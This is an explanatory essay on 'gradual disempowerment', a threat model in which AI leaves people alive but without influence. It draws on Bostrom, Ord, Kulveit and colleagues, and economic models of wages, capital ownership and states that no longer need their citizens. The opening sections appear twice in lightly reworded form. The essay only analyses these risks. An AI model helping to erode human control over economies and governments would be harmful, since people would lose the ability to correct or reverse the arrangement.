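# Why some expect AI to change the human condition for the worse without killing people

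## What the pessimists claim, and how it differs from predicting extinction

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern mass death from engineered pandemics, war or a machine that turns on its makers. Some researchers expect a different bad outcome, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose their say over the future. In a hypothetical country of this kind, AI does nearly all the work. Crime is low and public services run well. Households live on a state payment or on shares, and most are richer than their grandparents were. Elections still take place, but the winners ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. They follow the answers because ministers who didn't got worse results. Company boards also defer to their software, because share prices fell each time they overruled it. Much of what the economy produces goes into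 data centres whose purpose few people could explain. People were not forced into this arrangement, but they can no longer change it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes most of this picture and gave the process its name. In the process it describes, people lose power through many small handovers to AI, each reasonable on its own, without anyone seizing power. The boardroom example comes from a profile, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

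Anyone who calls such a world a catastrophe must defend three claims. The first is a forecast that advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work, will arrive and that firms and governments will use it. The second is that people will then lose influence instead of continuing to direct the machines as an owner directs a staff. The third is a value judgement that the result is bad enough to be comparable to extinction.

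Many people accept one of these claims and reject another. An economist may expect rapid automation but also expect voters to keep control of the proceeds. Someone else may expect people to lose control but not think that would be bad. 80,000 Hours lists a similar view among the objections to its own worry, namely that such a future might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. If a machine proves a hard theorem, we learn something about the technology but very little about who will hold power afterwards or whether we should regret it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state as a rule for all arguments about AI catastrophe that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

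### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition includes futures where nobody dies. Bostrom divided existential risks into four kinds. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on, but humanity never develops into posthumanity, a condition with capacities far beyond present human ones. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but covers only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation changes gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or almost vanished.

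In this scheme, whether a harm is permanent matters more than how horrific it is. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as "endurable", meaning only that humanity could eventually recover from it.

Toby Ord (2020) made the same point in *The precipice* using the idea of lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. For Ord, humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures. Those futures might contain no humans (extinction), no civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or an intact civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value, which he called an unrecoverable dystopia. On this view, an existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies.

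The comfortable country described above does not fit neatly into Ord's list. It is not terrible to live in, and the two sides disagree about whether it has "little or no value". It fits Bostrom's shriek or whimper better, because he defines those categories by comparing an outcome with what might have been. A pessimist who calls a pleasant world a "catastrophe" therefore needs to explain what better future people missed.

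Even the core idea of lost potential is not fully settled. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that it is not completely clear what existential catastrophe means, and asks, among other things, whether to define it by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). Suppose people have given up control but still have a one-in-a-hundred chance of regaining it. If potential means the best future still open to them, they have lost rather little, but the expected value of their future may have collapsed.

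### Influence, welfare and freedom

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This definition doesn't specify people's welfare (how well they live) or their freedom (how far others leave them alone to live as they choose).

One resident of the imagined country eats well, has excellent doctors, lives where she likes and publishes what she thinks, but her vote, work and spending change nothing of consequence. She has welfare and freedom, but almost no influence. If the state began treating her discontent with drugs without her consent, she might feel happier, but she would have lost her freedom. Her great-grandfather, a coal miner, lived worse than she does in almost every respect, but when he and his workmates went on strike, the trains stopped and ministers came to negotiate.

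The example also shows why a pessimist might care about influence even when life is good. The miner could defend what he had, but his great-granddaughter would have nothing to bargain with if the systems that provide her comforts stopped doing so. Some pessimists would add a separate argument, that steering one's own future is valuable in itself.

Predicting permanent disempowerment carries a different burden of proof from predicting extinction, and I would not call it a lighter one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone predicting extinction must explain why people scattered across the planet in very different circumstances would all die, and why intervention and adaptation would both fail. Anyone predicting permanent disempowerment must explain why people could not take their authority back, though they need no mechanism of killing. Showing that people delegate decisions to AI is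 not enough, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions able to revise the whole arrangement.

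## What the pessimists claim, and how it differs from predicting extinction

Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern mass death from engineered pandemics, war or an AI that attacks people. Some researchers expect a different bad outcome, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose their say over the future. In a hypothetical country of this kind, AI does nearly all the work, crime is low and public services run well. Households live on a state payment or on shares, and most are richer than their grandparents were. Elections still take place, but the winners ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. They follow the answers because ministers who did otherwise did worse. Company boards also defer to their software, because share prices fell each time they overruled it. Much of what the economy produces goes into data centres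 whose purpose few people could explain. People were not forced into this arrangement, but they can no longer change it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes most of this picture and gave its name to the process, in which people lose power through many small, locally reasonable handovers to AI, without anyone seizing power. The boardroom example comes from a profile, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

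Anyone who calls such a world a catastrophe must defend three claims. The first is a forecast that firms and governments will use advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work, once it arrives. The second is that people will then lose influence rather than continue to direct the machines as an owner directs a staff. The third is a value judgement that the result is bad enough to be compared with extinction.

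Many people accept one of these claims and reject another. An economist may expect rapid automation but also expect voters to keep control of the proceeds. Someone else may expect people to lose control but not think that would be bad. 80,000 Hours includes a similar view in its list of objections to its own worry, namely that such a future might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. Evidence for one claim may also leave the others unsettled. If a machine proves a hard theorem, that is evidence about the technology, but it has little bearing on who will hold power afterwards or whether anyone should regret it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) caution in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step towards AI catastrophe of any kind does not automatically support the whole pathway.

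### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Curtailed potential includes futures in which nobody dies. Bostrom sorted the possibilities into four kinds. A bang is sudden extinction. In a crunch, human life goes on, but humanity never develops into what he called posthumanity, a condition with capacities far beyond present human ones. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but covers only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or barely survive.

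In this scheme, whether a harm is permanent matters more than how horrific it is. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as "endurable", meaning only that humanity could eventually recover from it.

Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, put the same idea in terms of lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. For Ord, humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures. That set might contain no humans (extinction), no civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or an intact civilisation in a terrible form with little or no value, which he called an unrecoverable dystopia. An existential catastrophe is therefore the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies.

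The comfortable country is hard to place in Ord's list, because it is not terrible to live in and the two sides disagree about whether it has much value. It fits better under Bostrom's shriek or whimper, since those categories depend on how an outcome compares with what might have been. A pessimist who calls a pleasant world a "catastrophe" therefore has to explain what better future people missed.

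Philosophers have not settled what lost potential means, either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether to define existential catastrophe by a loss of potential or by a loss of expected value (the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability). The choice matters if people have given up control but still have a one-in-a-hundred chance of regaining it. If potential means the best future still open to them, they have lost little of it, though the expected value of their future may have fallen sharply.

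### Influence, welfare and freedom

Kulveit and colleagues call people disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. This definition leaves open how well they live and how free they are to live as they choose without interference.

One resident of the imagined country eats well, has excellent doctors, lives where she likes and publishes what she thinks. But nobody needs her work, and neither her vote nor her spending changes anything of consequence. She has welfare and freedom, but almost no influence. If the state began to treat discontent with drugs without asking her, she might feel happier, but she would have lost her freedom. Her great-grandfather, a coal miner, lived worse than she does in almost every respect, but when he and his workmates went on strike, the trains stopped and ministers came to negotiate.

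The miner could defend what he had, but his great-granddaughter keeps her comforts only as long as the systems that provide them keep doing so, and she has nothing to bargain with if they stop. That is one reason to care about influence even when life is good. Some pessimists would add that steering one's own future is valuable in itself, but a person can want influence for protection without holding that view.

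Predicting this outcome carries a different burden of proof from predicting extinction. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, anyone who predicts extinction must explain why people scattered across the planet in very different circumstances would all die, and why intervention and adaptation would both fail. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment doesn't have to explain how people would be killed, but must explain why they could not take their authority back. Delegation alone is not enough to show this, since people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement.

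The two predictions also overlap. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because people need substantial resources to flourish and might lose control of them. But the catastrophe they describe would begin well before that, while people were still alive and perhaps prosperous.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

The six authors, among them researchers at Charles University in Prague, the University of Montreal and the University of Toronto, released the paper in January 2025. Later that year the International Conference on Machine Learning published an eleven-page version as a position paper, a format for arguing a viewpoint, under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The work is conceptual and draws on economics, history and political science. It makes six claims:

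1. Economies, governments and other large social systems respond to what people do and broadly deliver what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
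4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can turn economic power into favourable regulation, for example, and the regulation into more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and together, people become disempowered. In the extreme they cannot even feed or protect themselves, which would be an existential catastrophe.

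Nothing on the list requires AI systems to disobey people. Researchers usually use "alignment" to mean how far an AI system does what the people it serves want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, and argue that an economy or a state can lose its alignment even while every AI system inside it follows its instructions. Their scenario therefore differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against the will of the people who run them.

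The pessimists' argument rests on the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need people. The paper gives the example of a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly acting from self-interest, keep a long supply chain running, and because the customer earns money by doing work that somebody else wants. Nobody in the chain has to care about the customer. Governments also depend on people. Even a totalitarian state needs humans to staff its security forces, and they can refuse orders.

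Implicit influence is the influence people have because institutions cannot run without their work, taxes and cooperation. Explicit influence is what they exert on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or giving to a cause. Explicit influence can depend on implicit influence, as when a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. A vote depends less directly on anyone's usefulness, but it does depend on officials who honour the result and on a state that would face some consequence for ignoring it. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more than people realise, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

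That last point explains why the mechanism is easy to miss. It also means that the authors cannot point to a society that stopped needing people altogether and show what followed. 80,000 Hours defends the starting point by noting that humanity has greatly increased its numbers, wealth and average lifespan despite wars and pollution. This is decent evidence that institutions have served people on the whole, but it does not show why they did.

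Slavery is an awkward case for the premise because plantations badly needed labour and still treated the labourers atrociously. Being needed does not by itself secure good treatment. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have produced abhorrent results while depending on people, but they reply that dependence still left people some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. On this reading, the premise is that dependence limits how badly a system can treat people, and that AI could remove the limit. This version is easier to defend, and it allows that law, habit and conscience may provide much of the protection. Optimists and pessimists about human influence disagree mainly about how well these could protect people on their own.

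The paper describes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. For example, AI-run businesses might bid up the price of land and energy beyond what people can afford, or a state that no longer needs its citizens might treat them as a nuisance to manage.

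Most readers will agree that absolute disempowerment is bad. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a less clear-cut case against relative disempowerment. It calls the cultural version "not obviously bad in and of itself", and the main concern it raises is that people could no longer correct a harmful drift. It describes the economic version as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody lived worse than today, citing Ord. A reader who does not share Ord's concern with unrealised futures could accept relative disempowerment, as long as it did not become absolute. The pessimist's best answer is that it might, since people with a negligible share of influence would have little power to protect what they still have.

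### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be "better off" for it. He expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to build and repair them, at least until they could reproduce by themselves, which is nearly the premise of the 2025 paper. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, brought the theme to readers of Wired in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He quoted a passage that had disturbed him before he learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. In it, people drift into such dependence on machines that they must accept the machines' decisions, though they never hand over power or have it seized. The passage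 also describes a humane elite that keeps everyone else occupied and perhaps happy, but not free. In the 2010s the discussion moved to blogs and internet forums. Scott Alexander wrote in 2016 about automated companies that trade with one another and need no human customers. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* that machine learning would make society better at getting what it can measure, leading to a slow-rolling catastrophe. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the work of Kulveit and colleagues as further support for Christiano's prediction.

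The subject had reached the general press by October 2026, when CBS News reported in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that AI increasingly excels at frontier mathematics, hard science and coding, and that companies release new assistants almost daily to take over parts of people's work and lives. Handing decisions to AI has thus become an ordinary choice for firms and households. Sienicki and Sienicki caution, however, that many catastrophe scenarios still depend on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated. CBS News illustrates the pressure on firms to hand decisions to AI with an imaginary hammer maker whose boss has known the workers' families for years. A competitor buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and for less money. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the boss must replace the staff or go out of business.

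## How people could lose economic influence when their labour is no longer needed

The workers the hammer maker lets go will look for other jobs. For two centuries, people in their position have mostly found them, and at rising pay, because machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person has to decide which calculation to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to break this pattern because it may be able to do both.

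As AI does more tasks, wages first rise and later fall, and a growing share of all income goes to whoever owns the machines. Firms produce for customers who can pay, so production shifts towards what the owners and their AI-run businesses buy.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a mathematical model of the first part of this process. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task people can. Their model divides all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet needs almost none, while walking on two legs over rough ground needs a great deal, though people find it easy. As computing improves, machines become able to do tasks higher in the ranking that previously only people could do.

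The tasks are complements, which means extra work on one is of little use while the others lag behind. When machines take over a task, people move to the tasks that machines can't do, and their work there becomes more valuable because what the machines produce is now plentiful. This raises wages, but crowding the same workers into fewer and fewer tasks lowers them. Wages rise at first because the gain in productivity is the larger effect, then fall once the crowding outweighs it.

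Wages can collapse before machines can do everything. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, each as productive as a worker. The machines spread out over the tasks they can do, and the workers over the rest. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than a machine does, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the number of machines, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten machines per worker the limit is ten elevenths, or about 91%. Beyond it there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone. Some people have to take work that a machine could do, at a machine's rate of pay, and since anyone can switch jobs in this model, their competition pulls down every other wage too.

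The figures below follow from Korinek and Suh's equations for this case, assuming tasks are strong complements. A worker without any machines earns 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
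| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Output rises all the way down the table, while the wage falls by about 85% from its peak.

The table holds the number of machines fixed, but in reality people would build more of them, which makes labour scarce again and pushes wages back up. What happens to wages therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds compared with investment. Korinek and Suh simulated this with standard textbook values. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never reach the last one, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in step. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up, after which the economy grows by 18% a year and wages stay flat. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI automates a large block of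 work quickly but leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse in this case too, but they recover from about the ninth year, because by then there are enough machines to make labour scarce again.

The periods of 20 and five years come from a guess that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made in May 2023, so they have little value as forecasts. The more durable result is that what happens to wages depends on whether there is an upper limit to the complexity of what people can do. If there is, full automation eventually arrives and wages collapse, however much people save. If not, wages may rise forever, provided that enough hard tasks remain.

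The prospect that some tasks will always stay with people is less reassuring if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh reran the mildest scenario, in which people keep those tasks, and gave such a resource a 10% share of income. Wages peaked after about ten years, and labour was no longer scarce after 25.

### A ceiling on pay

Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that once AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing, a wage cannot stay above the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

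Suppose a bookkeeper earns $60,000 a year. An AI system can do her job equally well, but it uses $90,000 worth of computing a year, so she keeps the job and could bargain for up to $90,000. Then better software cuts the computing bill to $30,000. Her employer will pay her $30,000 at most, unless she can move to other work that is more expensive to automate. Even if the economy later grows a hundredfold, that ceiling stays at $30,000 as long as the job takes the same amount of computing at the same price. The ceiling doesn't fall to zero, because her work frees $30,000 worth of computing for other uses.

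Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay the same while the economy grows. Energy production and logistics are plausible bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts are plausibly supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary jobs. Wages in both kinds of work are capped at the cost of having AI do the job, because employers would automate any job that paid more. With wages capped and computing power growing without limit, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

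Restrepo also proves a more encouraging result, that total wages are at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to produce. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's finding that the wage falls back to 1. That is what a worker earns with no machines at all, and Restrepo also compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing. Under either result, wages could still fall steeply from a peak that earlier automation made possible.

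The guarantee covers workers as a group, so an individual can still lose badly. It also assumes that skill and computing are the only scarce resources. If farming needs land, the people in the zone without AI have to outbid AI businesses for it. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in that case, but he expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents combined would still rise, though that helps only people who collect rent.

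### From lower pay to less influence

According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. People therefore do most of the work and buy most of what is produced. Firms produce for buyers who can pay, and need alone gives them no reason to produce, so if income shifts to different buyers, production will shift too.

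Suppose total income is 100. Households receive 60, which grows by 3% a year. AI-run businesses receive the other 40 and reinvest it, so that it grows by 30% a year. The households' share of income falls below half before the end of the second year. After 20 years, households receive about 108, 80% more than at the start, but the businesses receive about 7,600, so the households' share is only about 1.4%. These growth rates are only illustrations, but a slower boom would also shrink the households' share, just more gradually. At 18%, the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations, households would receive 9% of income after 20 years.

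A fall in households' share of income is a form of relative disempowerment. When households hold 60% of income, a developer choosing between flats and a data centre has good reason to consider tenants. If their share falls to 1.4%, the data centre's operator will usually outbid them for the site. Shops would still compete for households' custom, so the choice of shoes might be better than ever, but a household boycott would not affect a company whose customers are other companies. Strikes would also lose their force. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, whereas in his AGI economy they would not be missed. He also sees a loss of purpose in this.

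Kulveit and colleagues describe several pressures that could speed up the shift from human labour to AI. Employers must meet minimum wage and safety rules and pay payroll taxes for human workers, while few equivalent costs apply to AI. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, which would make people less competitive even before AI can do the work. People could lose influence even if they keep their income, since an owner who approves whatever software recommends exercises little control over their wealth.

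### Comparative advantage

Many economists' first reply is that people will always have something to sell. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by hiring him, because his typing frees her time for legal work. Similarly, AI could be better than people at everything and still leave them the jobs where its lead is smallest.

Comparative advantage means that both sides gain from trade, but it guarantees people only what they could earn without trading, which is less than people often assume. Restrepo also explains why the two sides wouldn't just specialise. If AI did half of all essential work and people did the other half, AI's output would keep growing while people's stayed the same, and this would hold back growth. AI would therefore end up doing both kinds of work, and its costs would set the price of both. In the lawyer example, the assistant keeps his job as long as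 he costs less than the lawyer's time. If she could copy herself for $30,000 a year, he would have to cost less than a copy to keep it.

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that labour becomes worthless only if people and machines are perfectly interchangeable, with no task left in which people have a comparative advantage. Task models predict a better outcome for workers even then. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, people and machines are interchangeable, yet workers still earn what it would cost to use a machine instead. Labour's share of income vanishes because the number of machines keeps growing while the population does not.

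Comparative advantage lets people keep earning some income. Whether that income covers rent and food depends on how strongly AI businesses bid for land and energy. Comparative advantage doesn't protect people's share of total income, so it does very little to preserve their influence.

### Demand for work done by people

Some buyers want a person to do the work. A concert by robots may sound identical, but the audience pays partly for the human performer. If such tastes are common, labour could keep a large share of income even after machines can do everything. Philip Trammell, an economist, makes the case for this in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and then explains why he doubts it.

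His example gives each person satisfaction of

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine goods can add up to ten units of satisfaction, and human services no more than one. Yet people tire of machine goods as these pile up, while human services stay scarce. With one unit of human services and five of machine goods per head, people spend about half their budget on the human services. If machine goods double to ten, that share rises to about 99%. Someone with a warehouse full of cars and clothes would rather have one concert ticket than a second warehouse.

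Trammell doubts that demand for human performers would preserve workers' economic influence. People would also spend money on other things that stay scarce, such as beaches, minerals and historical artefacts, and rivals can spend without limit on contests such as lawsuits, advertising and war. People also have limited time, and might turn down even a free concert by a human performer if they preferred the machine-made entertainment available by then. Arts, entertainment and recreation together now account for 1.1% of US output, and wages in the sector for less than 0.6%. Even if the sector grew to dominate the economy, a few stars might collect most of the pay.

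Restrepo's ceiling depends on the same question, because he assumes that enough computing can make up for any missing human touch. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it was not human. That argument is persuasive for medicine but weaker for a wedding or a football match, where the human presence is much of what people want. The ceiling doesn't apply to a job if no amount of computing can replace that presence.

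Societies could also reserve jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh show that wages could keep growing after full automation becomes possible if there are enough "nostalgic jobs", their term for jobs such as priest and judge. Among the protections that rest on work, only strong demand for human labour could preserve both workers' income and their share of total income. Its effect on influence would depend on the job. Human judges would still decide legal cases, but musicians couldn't stop the trains by going on strike, as miners did.

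### Who owns the machines

If most people owned a share of the machines, they could live on the returns instead of wages. But Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that ownership will become extremely narrow without deliberate policy. The essay set off a wide debate among economists at the turn of 2026.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer adds little to a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not substituted easily for labour in the United States. With advanced robots, returns would no longer fall in this way, because the robots could use the extra hammers themselves.

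Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. The poorer half of the population holds about half its wealth in housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private and closed to small investors. Privately held firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

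Albrecht accepts that capital's share may rise but disputes that it must approach 100%. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers wear and obsolescence and rewards them for waiting to spend their money. He thinks machines might lose 30% of their value a year, because each new generation of AI hardware makes the last one obsolete. If savers want another 3% for waiting, capital's share could approach 100% only if the return stayed above 33% a year forever, however many machines there were. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

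Albrecht's correction is useful, but it is less damaging than it looks. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, machines in a fully automated economy yield 50% a year, lose 10% to wear, and belong to savers who want a 4% return. Raising the loss to wear to Albrecht's 30% cuts long-run growth from 18% a year to 8%, but accumulation still never stops. The dispute therefore depends on what machines would earn once they no longer needed people to run them, which nobody has observed. Albrecht has a stronger argument when he says that scarce land could end the process. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, accumulation does stop while labour's share is above zero, but wages fare worse than in the version without one. A capital share of 80% would also mean a large loss of influence for anyone who owns no capital.

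Early and broad ownership would help households keep their economic influence, but only if they spend very little of their returns. In the earlier example, suppose households also own a quarter of the AI-run businesses. If they reinvest everything, they receive about 26% of all income after 20 years. If they spend enough that their stake grows by 10% a year instead of 30%, they receive about 3%. Either way they are richer than they would be without the shares. Ownership can therefore protect income rather well, but to protect their influence, households would have to save as large a share of their returns as the richest investors do and have some control over the managers or AI systems that run the firms.

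### Redistribution

Governments could instead tax the new wealth and share it out. Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive and worldwide tax on capital. They expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because governments will no longer need to let people keep large incomes as a reward for hard work. Restrepo mentions a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource whose returns go to everyone.

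Albrecht replies that workers would pay for a capital tax as long as wages still matter. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half, machines must earn 10% before tax. People build fewer machines until the return is that high, and with fewer machines each worker produces and earns less. A world tax treaty could stop investors from moving their money abroad, but not from spending it instead of investing. The argument is strongest early in the transition, because a household that has already lost most of its wages might gain more from the public payment than it loses in pay. Trammell and Patel concede that their tax would slow growth. In a later note they describe a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds paid out equally, as an alternative that would not discourage saving, but they warn that it would still let ownership concentrate.

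Coordinating taxes on capital across countries is a harder problem. Capital already moves more easily than people do, and Trammell and Patel expect automation to make it more mobile. Suppose an investor holds equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. At a 5% return, the investor would take about a decade to double their capital in the other country by sending all new investment there. At a 100% return, it would take a year. The low-tax country might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Land can't move, but natural resources earn only around 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

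If governments solved these problems, they could protect people's income fairly cheaply. In the example, total income after 20 years is about 7,700. Raising households to ten times their original income would take a transfer of some 6% of that total, while restoring their original 60% share would take nearly 59% every year. Households could therefore receive a modest basic income and still lose almost all their relative economic power. Those that relied on it would also depend on the state's willingness to keep paying. Trammell and Patel make the related point that only redistributing capital itself keeps "real power" widely spread.

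### What labour-market figures can show

The historical record favours the optimists. Labour's share of US income has held up through electrification and the arrival of computers, and the estimates that Trammell and Patel cite suggest that machines and people have complemented each other throughout. But all of this evidence comes from economies in which people were indispensable, so it can't show what happens once they no longer are. That is why Trammell and Patel can rely on the same estimates and still predict a break from the past pattern.

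Figures on AI adoption by firms and on jobs for young workers change sooner, and they mainly help show whether AI is taking over tasks. A drop in junior hiring would be equally consistent with the start of a lasting collapse, with Korinek and Suh's burst of automation, in which wages later recover, and with employers no longer training people for work they expect to automate. Adoption figures are just as ambiguous, because a firm that uses AI may be replacing its staff or making them more productive.

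High pay and a large share of income for workers would not settle the matter either. In the ten-machine example, when machines can do 80% of tasks, workers earn more than six times what they would without machines and take home 91% of all income, but the collapse begins soon after.

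## How governments could stop depending on their citizens

Households that live on a basic income need the government to keep paying it. At present, governments have practical reasons to look after their citizens, whom they need as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could supply much of the money, force and administration instead.

### Why rulers have had to bargain

For most of history, rulers could get these things only from the people they ruled. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this dependence did much to make states more inclusive and responsive. A king at war needs money quickly, and taking it by force is slow because people hide their grain or riot. Asking their representatives to agree is easier, but the representatives will want something in return. In 1297, Edward I of England, short of money for his wars, conceded that he would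 take certain taxes only with the common consent of the realm.

Mass armies gave ordinary people a similar claim. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men as young as 19 who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote. Governments also need officials who will carry out their orders. When rebel soldiers occupied Berlin in March 1920 and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, civil servants ignored him, workers across Germany went on strike, and he gave up within days. Even a secure government needs people to comply without constant coercion. Britain abandoned its poll tax in the early 1990s after millions refused to pay.

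A field experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, tested part of this argument. The authorities chose at random which of 356 neighbourhoods to collect property tax in. According to *The participation dividend of taxation*, only 11.6% of owners in the taxed neighbourhoods paid, against 0.1% elsewhere. Yet political participation, such as attending town hall meetings or submitting evaluations of the government, rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, cautions that many residents had never faced a demand for this tax before, so the effect might fade as they got used to it. The experiment also shows only that people demand more of a voice when the state tries to tax them, not that the government gives them one.

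Governments that depend on their people often give them no political power. Russia's tsars drew much of their revenue and most of their soldiers from the peasantry for centuries, and gave peasants no say in return. Dependence gives people something to withhold, but they have to organise before they can use it.

### Money, force and law without citizens

Governments have ordinary reasons to replace people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI administration to be faster and cheaper. They also note that AI officials would not take bribes or build rival factions if the government can control them. A country that kept people in charge of its defence might also fall behind one that didn't.

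The sources of government revenue would change even without a decision by the government. If AI does most of the work, its owners will receive most of the income, and the government will have to tax them. In 2022, taxes on company profits supplied only about 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the rest came from taxes on wages and spending. If households lived on state payments, a sales tax would not make the government depend on them for revenue again, because it would only return some of the government's own money.

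This would weaken tax strikes and the financial case for investing in people. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on educating a child, who then pays $150,000 more in tax over a lifetime. The education pays for itself, so even a ruler who doesn't care about children has a reason to fund it. If automation cuts the extra tax to $10,000, the government loses $90,000 and that ruler no longer has a reason to fund it, though voters may still want good schools and a decent minister may still provide them.

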